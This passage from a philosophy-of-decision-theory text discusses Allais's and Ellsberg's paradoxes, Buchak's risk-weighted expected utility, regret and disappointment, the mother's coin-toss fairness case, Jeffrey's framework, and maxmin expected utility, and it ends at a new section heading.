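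### Two people who turn down the same bet

Buchak describes Alice, who needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more, and Bob, who values the second $50 as much as the first. Both prefer $50 for certain to a coin flip for $100 or nothing, Alice because the extra money is worth little to her and Bob because he dislikes the risk. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by declining marginal utility.

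Buchak argues that the theory conflates how much a person values each outcome with how she wants to pursue the things she values. Two people can agree on how valuable and how likely each outcome is, and still disagree about how much risk of something worse to accept for a chance of something better. The risk function represents this attitude toward risk, which Buchak says is neither a belief nor a desire.

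Suppose a woman always turns down a coin flip on which she would lose $100 or gain $110, however rich she is. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if she maximizes expected utility, and extra money never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer, she must also turn down a coin flip on which she would lose $1,000 or gain any amount. If she refuses the small bet, her next $110 must be worth less to her than her last $100, so a dollar above that range is worth less than 10/11 of a dollar below it. This drop repeats every $210, so after $2,100 a dollar is worth less than 39% of what it was. The value of extra money shrinks so fast that even an infinite prize adds only a limited amount of utility.

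Bob doesn't have this problem. If r(p) = p² and he values all dollars equally, he turns down the small bet because its value to him is −100 + ¼ × 210 = −47.5. But he accepts the coin flip with the $1,000 loss if the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

A constructivist might object that we can't appeal to how much Bob "really" values money. Buchak can accept that, because she proves a representation theorem showing that preferences that obey somewhat weaker axioms than Savage's determine a person's probabilities, risk function and utilities (up to the choice of scale). We could then infer Bob's attitude to risk from his pattern of choices alone.

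Defenders of expected utility can accept that the two attitudes differ and still insist that r(p) = p is the only rational risk function. Buchak replies that rationality doesn't dictate a single attitude to risk, just as it doesn't dictate a single set of desires. Richard Pettigrew holds that expected utility theory can represent her risk-averse people, which Buchak denies. The best-known argument against her concerns people who make a series of choices, and single choices like Allais's can't test it.

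### Regret and disappointment

Defenders of the theory can also describe the outcomes more finely, as we did with the polite guest. If you choose B and draw ball 11, you get nothing when you could have had a million for certain, and you will probably regret it. If you choose D and draw ball 11, you will feel less regret, because most of the other balls would have given you nothing too. If "nothing, with regret" and plain "nothing" are different outcomes, B and D no longer match on ball 11, and the sure-thing principle doesn't apply.

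To see how bad the regret would have to be, let x be the utility of getting nothing with regret, and keep the other utilities at 0, 1 and 2. You prefer A to B only if 1 > 0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01x, so x must be below −9. The regret would have to be more than nine times as bad as missing out on a million dollars. If 5 million is worth only 1.2, x must be below −1, so the regret would still have to be worse than missing out on a million dollars. Some people may dread regret that much, but the Allais choices also appeal to people who don't.

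Baccelli and Mongin also object that the redescription is incomplete. Someone who chooses A and draws one of balls 1 to 10 has missed out on 5 million, and she might regret that too. To include every regret, they use a rule called minimax regret. The regret for each ball is the utility of the best prize available on that ball minus the utility of the prize received. Someone following the rule chooses the gamble whose largest regret is smallest.

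A's largest regret is u(5) − u(1), on balls 1 to 10, and B's is u(1) − u(0), on ball 11. If the first million matters more to you than the next four, you choose A. C and D have the same regrets as A and B, so you also choose C. Balls 12 to 100 cause no regret, whether they pay a million or nothing, because both gambles in a pair pay the same there. The rule therefore obeys the sure-thing principle and can't produce the Allais choices. According to Baccelli and Mongin, the same is true of more sophisticated theories that compare the gambles ball by ball.

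The result changes if D wins on balls 91 to 100, as Hagen suggested. C's largest regret is then u(5) − u(0), because you might miss the 5 million and get nothing, while D's is only u(1) − u(0), so you choose D. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden's regret theory can likewise yield A and D, because it assumes each gamble has a separate draw. But this kind of regret can't explain why anyone makes the Allais choices when looking at the original table.

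A disappointed person compares her prize with what her own gamble might have paid, whereas a regretful person compares it with what another gamble would have paid. Baccelli and Mongin adapt a rule by David Bell in which disappointment grows with the gap between a gamble's average payout and the prize. B pays 1.39 million on average and D pays half a million, so getting nothing is more disappointing after choosing B than after choosing D.

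They say that a cautious person who judges each gamble by its worst result will then choose A and D, but this seems to be a slip. Getting nothing from C is less disappointing than getting nothing from D, so C has the better worst result. Their conclusion follows if we average the results instead. Suppose, for example, that whenever a prize's utility falls short of the gamble's expected utility, we subtract the shortfall from the prize's utility. If the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.999, while C is worth 0.0121 and D is worth 0.02, so this person chooses A and D.

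But she violates the sure-thing principle. When balls 12 to 100 pay a million instead of nothing, she expects more, so drawing ball 11 disappoints her more. Baccelli and Mongin therefore see a dilemma. With a shared table, regret satisfies the principle but doesn't produce the Allais choices. Disappointment does produce them, but it violates the principle.

Someone who favours redescription could fairly answer that the averages just calculated are expected utilities, provided that we count the money and the disappointment together as the outcome. The principle then fails only for sums of money. The price is that it has very little left to say. We can't change the prizes on balls 12 to 100 and hold the outcome on ball 11 fixed, because the disappointment on ball 11 depends on those prizes. (Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson avoid treating this as a matter of feelings, by letting people care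 directly about what might have happened.)

### Money is a gamble too

So far we have treated a million dollars as a final outcome. But money is only useful for what it leads to. You might buy a house with it and become lifelong friends with the neighbours, or find lead in the soil.

In expected utility theory, it makes no difference whether we treat a million dollars as a final outcome or as a gamble over ways your life could go, because we can replace that gamble with its expected utility and get the same answer. In Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, this replacement can change the answer, because the weight on an outcome depends on its rank among all the outcomes of the whole gamble. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that Buchak's theory must therefore include everything that could eventually matter to the person, and that it then has trouble accounting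 for the Allais choices.

Thoma and Weisberg replace each sum of money with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0 for nothing, 1 for 1 million and 2 for 5 million. A is then no longer a certainty, since even a millionaire's life can go badly, and B's extra 1% risk is one more way for things to go wrong. If the curves have a standard deviation of 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = pˣ gives the Allais choices. At 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to 2.9 do, but a standard deviation that small requires you to be more than 99.99999999% sure that your life would go better with the million than without it. They also find that, on one natural way of filling in the details, the model Buchak used to explain the choices is risk-seeking.

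Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, offers two answers. One is to change the numbers. She thinks that 5 million is worth less than twice as much as 1 million to most people, and suggests a ratio of 1.3 to 1. She also makes the curves lopsided. With a million dollars, your life will probably go very well, with a small chance that it won't. Without the money, your life will probably be fine, with a small chance of something much better. With r(p) = p², this gives the Allais choices for a spread of up to 0.17. There is then about a 0.3% chance that life with the million falls below the halfway point between the two centres, and the same chance that life without it rises above that point.

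This shows the theory can accommodate the choices, though only with rather special numbers. To support a ratio below 2, Buchak cites the common assumption that utility is the logarithm of wealth. But on that assumption, the ratio falls to 1.3 only for someone who starts with about $5,000.

Her other answer is that people asked about Allais's gambles take the prizes at face value, as we expect in any thought experiment. They treat a million dollars as a stand-in for something good in itself, and their reasoning makes sense for gambles of that kind. If the prizes are in fact further gambles, people are misapplying good reasoning, and the theory is right not to endorse the result. This seems to me the better defence, but it makes a concession.

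It no longer follows that A and D are rational choices for someone who is offered real money and thinks through what it might bring her.

### Do people stand by their choices?

Allais sent out a questionnaire in 1952 and later reported that 46% of the answers to his two choices violated expected utility theory. In five experiments between 1968 and 1979, which Mongin reviews, the figure ranged from 27% to 61%. Four of these also tested whether people would stand by their choices after thinking about the arguments.

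In Kenneth MacCrimmon's 1968 study, business people chose between investments whose returns depended on the draw of a ball, with the returns laid out as in Savage's table. About 40% made the Allais choices. MacCrimmon then showed everyone two written answers, one defending Savage's principle and one defending the Allais choices, and asked which they found more logical. Buchak reports that 80% picked the Allais reasoning in one version and 50% in another. When MacCrimmon interviewed them afterwards, they moved towards Savage's principle, but he may have persuaded them while trying to check that they had understood.

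To avoid this, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in 1974 replaced the interview with a second round of choices. People chose, read an argument against their choices, and chose again. At the end, 17 of 29 made the Allais choices. In a second experiment, different people rated the arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but most of their choices followed expected utility theory. Slovic and Tversky drew no firm conclusion. Also in 1974, Herbert Moskowitz let his subjects discuss the arguments with each other. They moved towards expected utility theory, though a significant proportion kept the Allais choices.

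MacCrimmon and Larsson asked 19 people in 1979 to score general rules from 0 to 10. On average, a rule favouring certainty scored higher than the rules behind expected utility. Yet the ten people whose choices in Allais-type problems always fitted expected utility theory also preferred the certainty rule, so a high score is a poor guide to what a person will do. Mongin would count only people whose final choices match the rules they endorse. V. Eli did something like this in a 2017 doctoral thesis, which Mongin cites, and found that more of these people supported the certainty rule than expected utility.

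In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to obey, had them choose between lotteries, and let them reconsider when their choices conflicted with those axioms. Many people wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit. Buchak's claim that people stick with the Allais choices on reflection is therefore too strong as a generalization, though some people clearly do.

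People can also make the same choices for different reasons. The philosopher James Joyce suggests that the offer of a sure million leads people to think of it as already theirs, so that getting nothing feels like a loss. In the choice between C and D they have no million to lose. He and Buchak agree that it would be irrational to let the way a choice is described shift one's preferences like this. Adam Oliver looked for people's reasons in 2003, using health outcomes instead of money. Of his 38 subjects, 14 made the Allais choices, and 7 of those explained both choices. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three gave a mixture. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that only some of the people who choose A and D are weighing risk as Buchak describes.

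A majority can't settle what is rational, since people can reflect carefully and still accept a bad argument. But these experiments can rule out some explanations. If a woman has understood Savage's table, endorses a rule that favours certainty and still chooses A and D, we can't dismiss her choices as a slip she would correct if someone pointed it out. The fact that other people changed their minds doesn't count against her either, because they may care less about certainty than she does.

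## The mother's coin: caring about fair chances and about what might have been

The Allais choices concern a person's own prizes. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond challenged independence with a case about fairness to other people. In the version in Bradley and Stefánsson's *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015), a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally and have an equal right to it. One of them will die. Most of us would find the death less bad if the hospital had drawn lots than if it had simply picked someone, because the patient who died would at least have had a chance.

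Mark Machina, another economist, gave a gentler version in 1989. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child directly.

Let A be giving the treat to Abbie and B giving it to Ben. By independence,

if A ∼ B, then ½A + ½B ∼ ½B + ½B = B.

So the toss has to be exactly as good as giving Ben the treat, and she can't prefer it. If she slightly favours Ben, as she does in the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she still can't prefer the toss, because its utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities and an average can't be higher than both.

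Her preference also violates the sure-thing principle.

| Act | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | Abbie gets the treat | Ben gets the treat |
| Give it to Abbie | Abbie gets the treat | Abbie gets the treat |
| Reversed toss | Ben gets the treat | Abbie gets the treat |
| Give it to Ben | Ben gets the treat | Ben gets the treat |

The first two acts have the same outcome on heads. If we change that shared outcome to "Ben gets the treat", the first act becomes "give it to Ben" and the second becomes the reversed toss. Since she prefers the toss over giving the treat to Abbie, she would have to prefer giving it to Ben over the reversed toss. But she likes the reversed toss just as much as the original one.

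Buchak's theory doesn't help here. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is never higher than the utility of its best prize. If both outcomes are equally good, then on this theory the toss is exactly as good as either, whatever the mother's attitude to risk.

### Why she doesn't toss again

Suppose the coin lands heads, so Abbie wins. In Machina's story, Ben then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abbie the treat. He argues that she should toss again, since she is about to give Abbie the treat. If this argument were good, it would work after every toss Ben lost. His mother tells him that he has had his chance.

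Machina thinks the mother is being consistent, because her preferences are about the whole procedure. A plan to toss again if Ben loses would give Ben a ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾ chance of the treat. She wanted the children to have equal chances, so she would have turned this plan down at the start, and she has the same reason to turn it down now. Ben argues as if there had never been a toss. That is harmless for people who obey independence, because outcomes that can no longer happen don't affect how they compare the ones that still can, but the mother cares about the chance that Ben had and lost.

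She also doesn't need willpower to stick to her plan, because once the coin has landed, she would rather give Abbie the treat than toss again.

### Unfairness as part of the outcome

The philosopher John Broome replied to Diamond that if fairness matters to someone, it belongs in the description of the outcome. "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Abbie gets the treat because her mother picked her" are then different outcomes. If the fair outcomes have a utility of 1 and the unfair ones 0, the toss is worth 1 and giving the treat directly to either child is worth 0, so the mother maximizes expected utility by tossing the coin. This also explains why she stops after one toss, since once Abbie has won, giving her the treat is already fair.

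This redescription is more natural than adding regret to the Allais gambles, because fairness is the reason the mother would give, and it doesn't have to be a feeling. Even if both children were too young to understand what the coin was for, she might still think she owed them equal chances. Regret and frustration are feelings, and the Allais choices can make sense without them. In the textbook's version, the ball is drawn after your death and your children receive the money without ever learning about the gamble. Nobody will feel frustrated, but you might still prefer the safe option.

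The two cases also differ in how strong the concern must be. The mother is indifferent between the children, so the slightest concern for fairness makes her prefer the toss. In the Allais gambles, regret had to outweigh a much better chance of a large prize.

Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, give another argument against redescribing the Allais gambles. Suppose we split the risky gamble in each pair into two stages, as we did to show that the Allais choices violate independence. Each gamble then gives you an 11% chance of reaching a second draw for 5 million or nothing. If you reach it and lose, you have just missed 5 million in either gamble. Mongin and Baccelli see no reason why you should be more disappointed in one than in the other, since the first draw is over and "bygones are bygones".

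An Allais chooser could insist that the first draw still matters to her, but she would have to explain why. The mother can easily explain that the toss still matters after it is over because it gave Ben his chance.

But if an outcome includes the way it came about, some combinations of states and outcomes are impossible, such as a coin toss that leads to a treat given without a coin toss. Savage's theory requires preferences about acts that would produce such combinations, while Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory does not.

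### Jeffrey's theory

Savage treats acts, states and outcomes as three different kinds of thing. Jeffrey uses only propositions, such as "it rains", "I study tonight" or "Ben gets the treat". We can think of a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. A person has a degree of belief in each proposition and a view about how desirable its truth would be. An act is a proposition that she can make true by choosing to.

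Most propositions can be true in many ways, some better than others. Suppose that p₁, …, pₙ are ways for p to be true, that no two of them can hold together, and that they cover every possibility. The desirability of p is then

Des(p) = Des(p₁)·P(p₁ given p) + … + Des(pₙ)·P(pₙ given p).

The weight on each way p could be true is its probability given p. We get the same answer however we divide p up. This is a practical advantage over Savage's theory, which requires us to describe outcomes in enough detail to cover everything that matters.

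For example, suppose a student can study tonight or go to a party. If she passes tomorrow's exam she will get a job worth 10 to her, however she spent the evening. If she fails, a dull evening of study is worth 0 and a good party is worth 1. She thinks she has a 0.8 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.4 chance if she goes to the party. Then

- Des(study) = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Des(party) = 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6

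so she studies. Now suppose the employer withdraws the job, and passing is worth 0. Studying is then worth 0 and the party is worth 0.6, so she goes to the party.

We changed only the outcome of passing, which was the same for both acts before the change and the same for both acts after it. If we treat "pass" and "fail" as states, the student has violated the sure-thing principle. But there is obviously nothing wrong with her preferences, since she studied only to improve her chance of getting the job.

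Savage would answer that passing isn't a proper state, because it depends on what she does. He would need states such as "she would pass only if she studied" and "she would pass either way". In the first state, studying gets her the job and going to the party doesn't, so the two acts no longer have the same outcome and the violation disappears. Jeffrey can leave the problem as the student sees it, because his formula uses the probability of passing given each act.

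Jeffrey's theory replaces the sure-thing principle with a weaker condition called averaging, which applies to any two propositions p and q that can't both be true. If p is better than q, then "p or q" must be worse than p and better than q. If they are equally good, "p or q" must be just as good as each of them. The student satisfies this condition both times. With the job on offer, for instance, the value of studying lies between the value of studying and passing and the value of studying and failing.

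Another axiom, impartiality, links preferences to beliefs. Suppose that p, q and r are mutually exclusive, that p and q are equally good, and that r is better than both. If "p or r" is as good as "q or r", then p and q must be equally probable. Otherwise, r would have a larger share of the probability when combined with the less probable one, which would make that combination better. Impartiality requires this test to have the same result whichever r we use, as long as r is better or worse than p and q. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

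The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem in 1966. It also requires that preferences be complete, transitive and continuous, and that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, for example by adding how a coin would land. Preferences that meet all these conditions can be represented by a probability function and a desirability function related by the formula above.

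But the probabilities needn't be unique. Suppose a woman gives sun a probability of 0.4 and a desirability of 1.5, and rain a probability of 0.6 and a desirability of −1, on a scale where the probability-weighted average is 0. We can multiply each proposition's probability by (1 + 0.4 × its desirability) and divide its desirability by the same number. Sun now has a probability of 0.64 and rain 0.36, but all her preferences stay the same, as long as no proposition has a desirability of −2.5 or lower. So we can't tell from her preferences whether she thinks sun or rain is more likely.

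### What would have happened on tails

At first sight Jeffrey's theory is no kinder to the mother than Savage's. If T is the proposition that she tosses the coin, then

Des(T) = ½ Des(Abbie gets the treat and T) + ½ Des(Ben gets the treat and T).

Jeffrey's theory allows the treat to be worth more after a toss, so "Abbie gets the treat and T" can be more desirable than "Abbie gets the treat", and the same goes for Ben. If the toss made no difference to either, its desirability would again be an average of the two and couldn't be higher than both.

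Bradley and Stefánsson think we should explain what makes the toss fair, rather than just label the outcome "fair", as Broome does. They say the toss is fair because the other child would have got the treat if the coin had landed the other way. To state this formally, they expand Jeffrey's set of propositions to include propositions about what would have happened.

The basic possibilities in their theory are combinations of worlds. One world in each combination is the actual one, and the others are the worlds that would have been actual if various suppositions had been true. A person assigns a probability and a utility to each combination. The desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the combinations in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true.

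To keep things simple, suppose the mother always tosses the coin but ignores the result if she has already decided who gets the treat. These are some of the possibilities, with desirabilities invented for illustration.

| What happens | What would have happened otherwise | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and Abbie gets the treat | On tails, Ben would have got it | 1 |
| Heads, and Abbie gets the treat | On tails, Abbie would still have got it | 0 |
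| Tails, and Ben gets the treat | On heads, Abbie would have got it | 1 |
| Tails, and Ben gets the treat | On heads, Ben would still have got it | 0 |

Letting the coin decide has a desirability of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Giving the treat to a particular child, whatever the coin does, has a desirability of 0. The mother maximizes desirability by letting the coin decide.

The Allais chooser differs from the mother only in which facts she cares about. For her, winning nothing is worse if another choice would have guaranteed her a prize. Bradley and Stefánsson use an example with small prizes and two choices. The first is between £2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of £2,500, a 66% chance of £2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between a 34% chance of £2,400 and a 33% chance of £2,500.

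Suppose she values every pound equally. The same kind of calculation as for regret shows that she makes the Allais choices if winning nothing after turning down the certain £2,400 is worse for her than losing £900. With the millions in Allais's own example, what might have been would have to matter to her as much as regret had to. The extended theory allows people to care that much, but it doesn't make it more likely that they do.

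The explanation of fairness also seems incomplete. If the mother secretly uses a coin with heads on both sides, it may still be true that Ben would have got the treat if the coin had landed tails, but he never had a chance of getting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theory (2019) by the same two authors, which instead adds propositions about objective chances to Jeffrey's theory. This seems to fit the mother better, since she wants each child to have a chance of one half. It can also account for the Allais choices, by letting the value of an extra 1% chance of nothing depend on how large that chance already was.

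### Getting back to expected utility

If desirability can depend on what might have been, what would we have to add to get back to expected utility? Bradley and Stefánsson use "expected utility" for the case where we can value an act one state at a time, by multiplying the probability of each state by the desirability of the act's outcome in that state and adding up the results. They assume that if a supposition is in fact true, what would happen under it is what actually happens. They then prove that desirability takes this form if and only if two conditions hold:

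- Once we know what happens, it doesn't matter what would have happened if something false had been true.
- What happens is probabilistically independent of what would have happened if something false had been true.

The first condition is a version of what they call ethical actualism, the view that only the actual world matters. The economist Paul Samuelson defended a form of independence on similar grounds in 1952. He argued that a coin can't land both heads and tails, so what you would get on tails shouldn't "contaminate" your choice between prizes on heads. The mother disagrees, and it is hard to see why that makes her irrational.

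A person can satisfy the sure-thing principle without being an ethical actualist, though writers often treat the two as the same. Suppose an aunt always favours Ben. When Abbie wins the toss, the aunt is still a little pleased that Ben would have won if the coin had landed the other way. She can satisfy the sure-thing principle by preferring, for each side of the coin, that Ben get the treat, whatever happens on the other side. But she isn't an actualist, because she cares about something that didn't happen.

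Bradley and Stefánsson also find the second condition implausible. Suppose you know that exactly one of two boxes contains a prize. You open one and find it empty, so you know you would have won if you had opened the other. You have learned what would have happened from what did happen, which the condition forbids. They add that game theorists rely on this kind of inference when they work out whether a player has made a move by asking what would have happened if she hadn't.

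This example seems less damaging to Savage than they suggest, because opening the other box is a different act, not a different state. If the states are "the prize is in the left box" and "the prize is in the right box", Savage's theory can handle the choice. The problem arises because their definition requires the expected utility formula to work for any set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive suppositions, including suppositions about what you do. They reply that even if the theory were limited to suitable cases, it still could not cover people like the mother, for whom the value of what happens depends on what might have happened. That is a better argument, but it depends entirely on the first condition.

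### Is Jeffrey's framework a good place to stand?

Mongin and Baccelli agree that rationality doesn't require people to maximize expected utility, but they don't think Jeffrey's theory is the way to show it. They criticize Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, which builds on Jeffrey's framework.

They object first to Bolker's assumptions. His theorem requires infinitely many propositions, none of them fully specific, so it doesn't apply to a simple model with a handful of possible worlds. Savage also requires infinitely many states, but other writers have derived expected utility with finitely many. Anyone who adds new propositions to Jeffrey's theory has to check that the enlarged set still meets Bolker's requirements. They also object that impartiality has no justification apart from its usefulness in the proof. That seems a little harsh, given the argument above about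 shares of probability, though that argument assumes that the person already weighs desirabilities by probabilities.

Jeffrey's theory also leaves out propositions with a probability of zero. If the mother is certain that she will toss the coin to decide, "I give the treat to Abbie without a toss" is not in her ranking, so the theory can't represent her preference for the toss. It can do so only if she thinks there is some chance that she will do what she thinks is unfair. Mongin and Baccelli note that events with zero probability matter in game theory and in multi-stage problems, where we often need to ask what someone would do at a point she is certain not to reach.

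Their most technical objection is about uniqueness. Different pairs of probability and desirability functions can fit the same preferences, so a formula that combines the two functions may hold for one pair and fail for another. This is true of the expected utility formula, so it is unclear what it means for a person's preferences to satisfy it. The objection threatens the results that recover expected utility more than the treatment of the mother, which only needs some desirability function to fit her preferences.

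We can restore uniqueness by assuming that there is no limit to how good or bad propositions can be, but Mongin and Baccelli find this artificial. James Joyce instead starts with both a person's preferences and her judgments about which propositions are more likely. On his approach, we can no longer derive all her beliefs from her preferences. Constructivists about probability will mind this, but realists have little reason to, since they think degrees of belief are real whether or not we can derive them from preferences.

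Mongin and Baccelli prefer to judge expected utility theory from the standpoint of theories that include it as a special case, such as Buchak's. This works well for Allais, but as we saw, Buchak's theory can't represent the mother's preference. Another rule could, such as ranking procedures by p(1 − p), where p is Abbie's chance of the treat. This is 0 if the mother picks either child, ¼ for a single toss, and 3/16 if Ben gets a second toss whenever he loses. But the rule doesn't explain why equal chances matter to her.

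### A defence or a replacement?

The mother's preferences fit a theory with one probability function and one real-valued desirability function, in which an act's value is a probability-weighted average. If Bayesian decision theory means only this, it can represent her preferences. It can also do so in sense (c) if the desirabilities reflect her real reason for tossing the coin. Jeffrey's followers count his theory as Bayesian, and there is no good reason to exclude it.

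But von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage claimed more than this. In their theories, we can value what happens on heads without considering what would have happened on tails. The mother shows that a reasonable person may refuse to do this, so Bradley and Stefánsson present their result as an argument against expected utility theory.

The disagreement with Broome is smaller than it looks. A combination of what happens and what would have happened is a very detailed outcome, and desirability is the average utility of such outcomes. Jeffrey's framework has the advantage that the mother doesn't need preferences about impossible coin tosses, but it rules out much less. Averaging still rules out preferring the toss to both "I toss and Abbie wins" and "I toss and Ben wins", but it allows the mother to care whether Ben would have got the treat if the toss had taken place on a Tuesday.

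## The Ellsberg urn: preferring known odds to unknown odds

In the Allais gambles and the mother's toss, everyone knows the odds. In *Risk, ambiguity, and the Savage axioms*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) described a choice in which you know only some of them. His urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A smaller urn, with one red ball and two others that may each be black or yellow, raises the same problem with easier arithmetic. You draw one ball without looking, and your bet pays the dollar amount in the table.

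| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

You choose between the first two bets, and then between the last two. Ellsberg expected many people to choose "red" and then "black or yellow", and experimenters have since found this pattern many times. "Red" has a 1/3 chance of winning, while "black" could have any chance from 0 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" has a 2/3 chance of winning, while "red or yellow" could have any chance from 1/3 to 1. Both times, these people choose the bet whose odds they know. Ellsberg called the lack of information about the odds "ambiguity", and economists call the preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion".

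### Red would have to be both more and less probable than black

Suppose a person with these preferences maximizes expected utility with some probability function P. She would rather have $100 than nothing, and every bet pays one or the other, so the bet with the higher expected utility is simply the one she thinks more likely to win. Then:

- She prefers "red" to "black", so P(red) > P(black).
- She prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", so P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and therefore P(black) > P(red).

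No probability function can satisfy both. Her choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because the two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, and the two pairs are otherwise identical.

Her utility for money can't explain these choices, since there are only two sums and she prefers the larger. Buchak's risk function can't explain them either, because with two prizes, risk-weighted expected utility can favour one bet over another only if that bet is more likely to win. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, observe that the choices conflict with any rule that uses probabilities in a reasonable way. Ellsberg's urn challenges the assumption that a rational person has a single probability function, whereas Allais's gambles challenge only how the theory uses probabilities.

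Describing the states more finely, by specifying what is in the urn as well as which ball you draw, doesn't remove the violation as long as the outcomes are sums of money. Both bets in a pair still pay the same whenever the ball is yellow, whatever the urn contains. Taking regret into account doesn't remove the violation either, because on a yellow ball you could not have done better with the other bet, and on the other balls the possible regrets are the same in both pairs.

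### Evidence too thin for a number

A Bayesian might tell her that she has the same information about black and yellow, so she should give each a probability of 1/3. She would then be indifferent in both choices. Gilboa and colleagues grant that these probabilities are fairly easy to assign in symmetrical examples like Ellsberg's, but they find something odd about doing so, which they explain with an example that Schmeidler published in 1989. You have tossed your own coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads. Someone hands you another coin, about which you know nothing. You would probably give heads a probability of 1/2 for both coins, but you have evidence that yours is balanced and only lack evidence that the other isn't. Gilboa and colleagues say that Bayesian theory can't express this difference.

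A Bayesian can express how much evidence she has through how easily she would change her mind. Suppose you start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Your own coin has since landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, while you have never seen the unknown coin tossed. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, your probability of heads on the next toss rises to 11/12 for the unknown coin, but only to 511/1012, or about 0.505, for your own. Before those ten tosses, though, the probability is 1/2 for both coins, so the difference in evidence doesn't affect a bet on the very next toss. The example also assumes that you can justify treating every bias as equally likely.

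That assumption is much harder to defend when there is no symmetry. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) imagine that you see a notice for a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites" and don't know whether these are enzymes, grammatical structures or something else. You might say the probability that all cydophines are abordites is 1/2, since the claim is either true or false. But you could also divide the possibilities into four and treat them as equally likely, which gives 1/4: the cydophines are a subclass of the abordites, the abordites are a subclass of the cydophines, the two classes don't overlap, or facts about one tell you nothing about the other. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler think it irrational to pick a number arbitrarily and insist that it is the probability.

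The stakes are higher when a government is deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. If its experts disagree about how likely this is, and war is the better choice if the probability is 90% but peace is better if it is 20%, the government could hardly defend a war by saying that it had to choose some number to satisfy Savage's axioms.

In *Rationality of Belief*, Gilboa and colleagues argue more generally that the axioms are neither sufficient nor necessary for rational belief. To show that the axioms aren't sufficient, they describe a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he concludes that his professors can't recognize his talent. He gave zero probability to being ordinary, and Bayes's rule can never raise a probability of zero. He is deluded, even though he may satisfy every axiom. A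 defender of the theory can accept this, because Savage meant the axioms only as a test of whether a person is consistent.

The claim that matters for Ellsberg's urn is that the axioms aren't necessary. Savage derives a person's probabilities from her preferences. But suppose we ask Bob whether he would rather have a prize that depends on a nuclear war in Asia or another prize for certain, and he has no preference yet. It would be sensible for him to consider how likely a war is and then decide. If he can't find a probability, he can't get one from Savage's theorem, because it starts from the preferences he is trying to form.

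The three authors conclude that rationality requires your preferences to be consistent with each other and your beliefs to have some support in evidence, and that these requirements can conflict. When the evidence is too thin, you may have to leave some options unranked or give up the sure-thing principle. They admit that neither response is perfectly rational, but think inventing a probability isn't either.

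Gilboa and colleagues also give a reason for taking the sure-thing principle less seriously in some cases than in others, though it doesn't help much with the single urn above. In another version of Ellsberg's example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people are indifferent between the colours in either urn, but would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins. To show that this violates the principle, we need states that specify a draw from each urn. You will draw from only one, so you will never learn which state was the actual one. They think a person might reasonably refuse to let such an artificial construction guide her. With the single urn, however, the violation concerns yellow balls, and you can see whether you have drawn one.

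### Judging a bet by its worst probability

If the evidence doesn't support one probability function, we can represent a person's beliefs with a set of them. Philosophers call such beliefs imprecise probabilities. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for using them in 1989, which they called maxmin expected utility. For each prospect, calculate the expected utility under every function in the set, and keep only the lowest result. Then choose the prospect whose lowest result is highest. In symbols, if C is the set, the value of a prospect f is

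V(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P.

Let $100 have a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. The set contains every probability function that gives red a probability of 1/3, black a probability between 0 and 2/3, and yellow the remainder. "Red" is worth 1/3 and "black" is worth 0, because the urn may contain no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3, but "red or yellow" is worth 1/3, because the urn may contain no yellow balls. The rule produces Ellsberg's choices by using different probability functions to evaluate different bets.

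With this set, the rule is extremely cautious. Since "black" is worth 0, the person would rather have one cent than a bet that pays a million dollars on a black ball. But the set doesn't have to contain every function that the urn allows. Ellsberg's choices follow as long as the probability of black is below 1/3 in some functions and above 1/3 in others. If that probability ranges only from 0.30 to 0.37, "black" is worth 0.30 and "red or yellow" is worth 0.63, so she still avoids these bets, but less strongly. However, she now has to justify both 0.30 and 0.37, which are arbitrary in the same way as the single probability she avoided choosing.

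### Averaging over the possible urns

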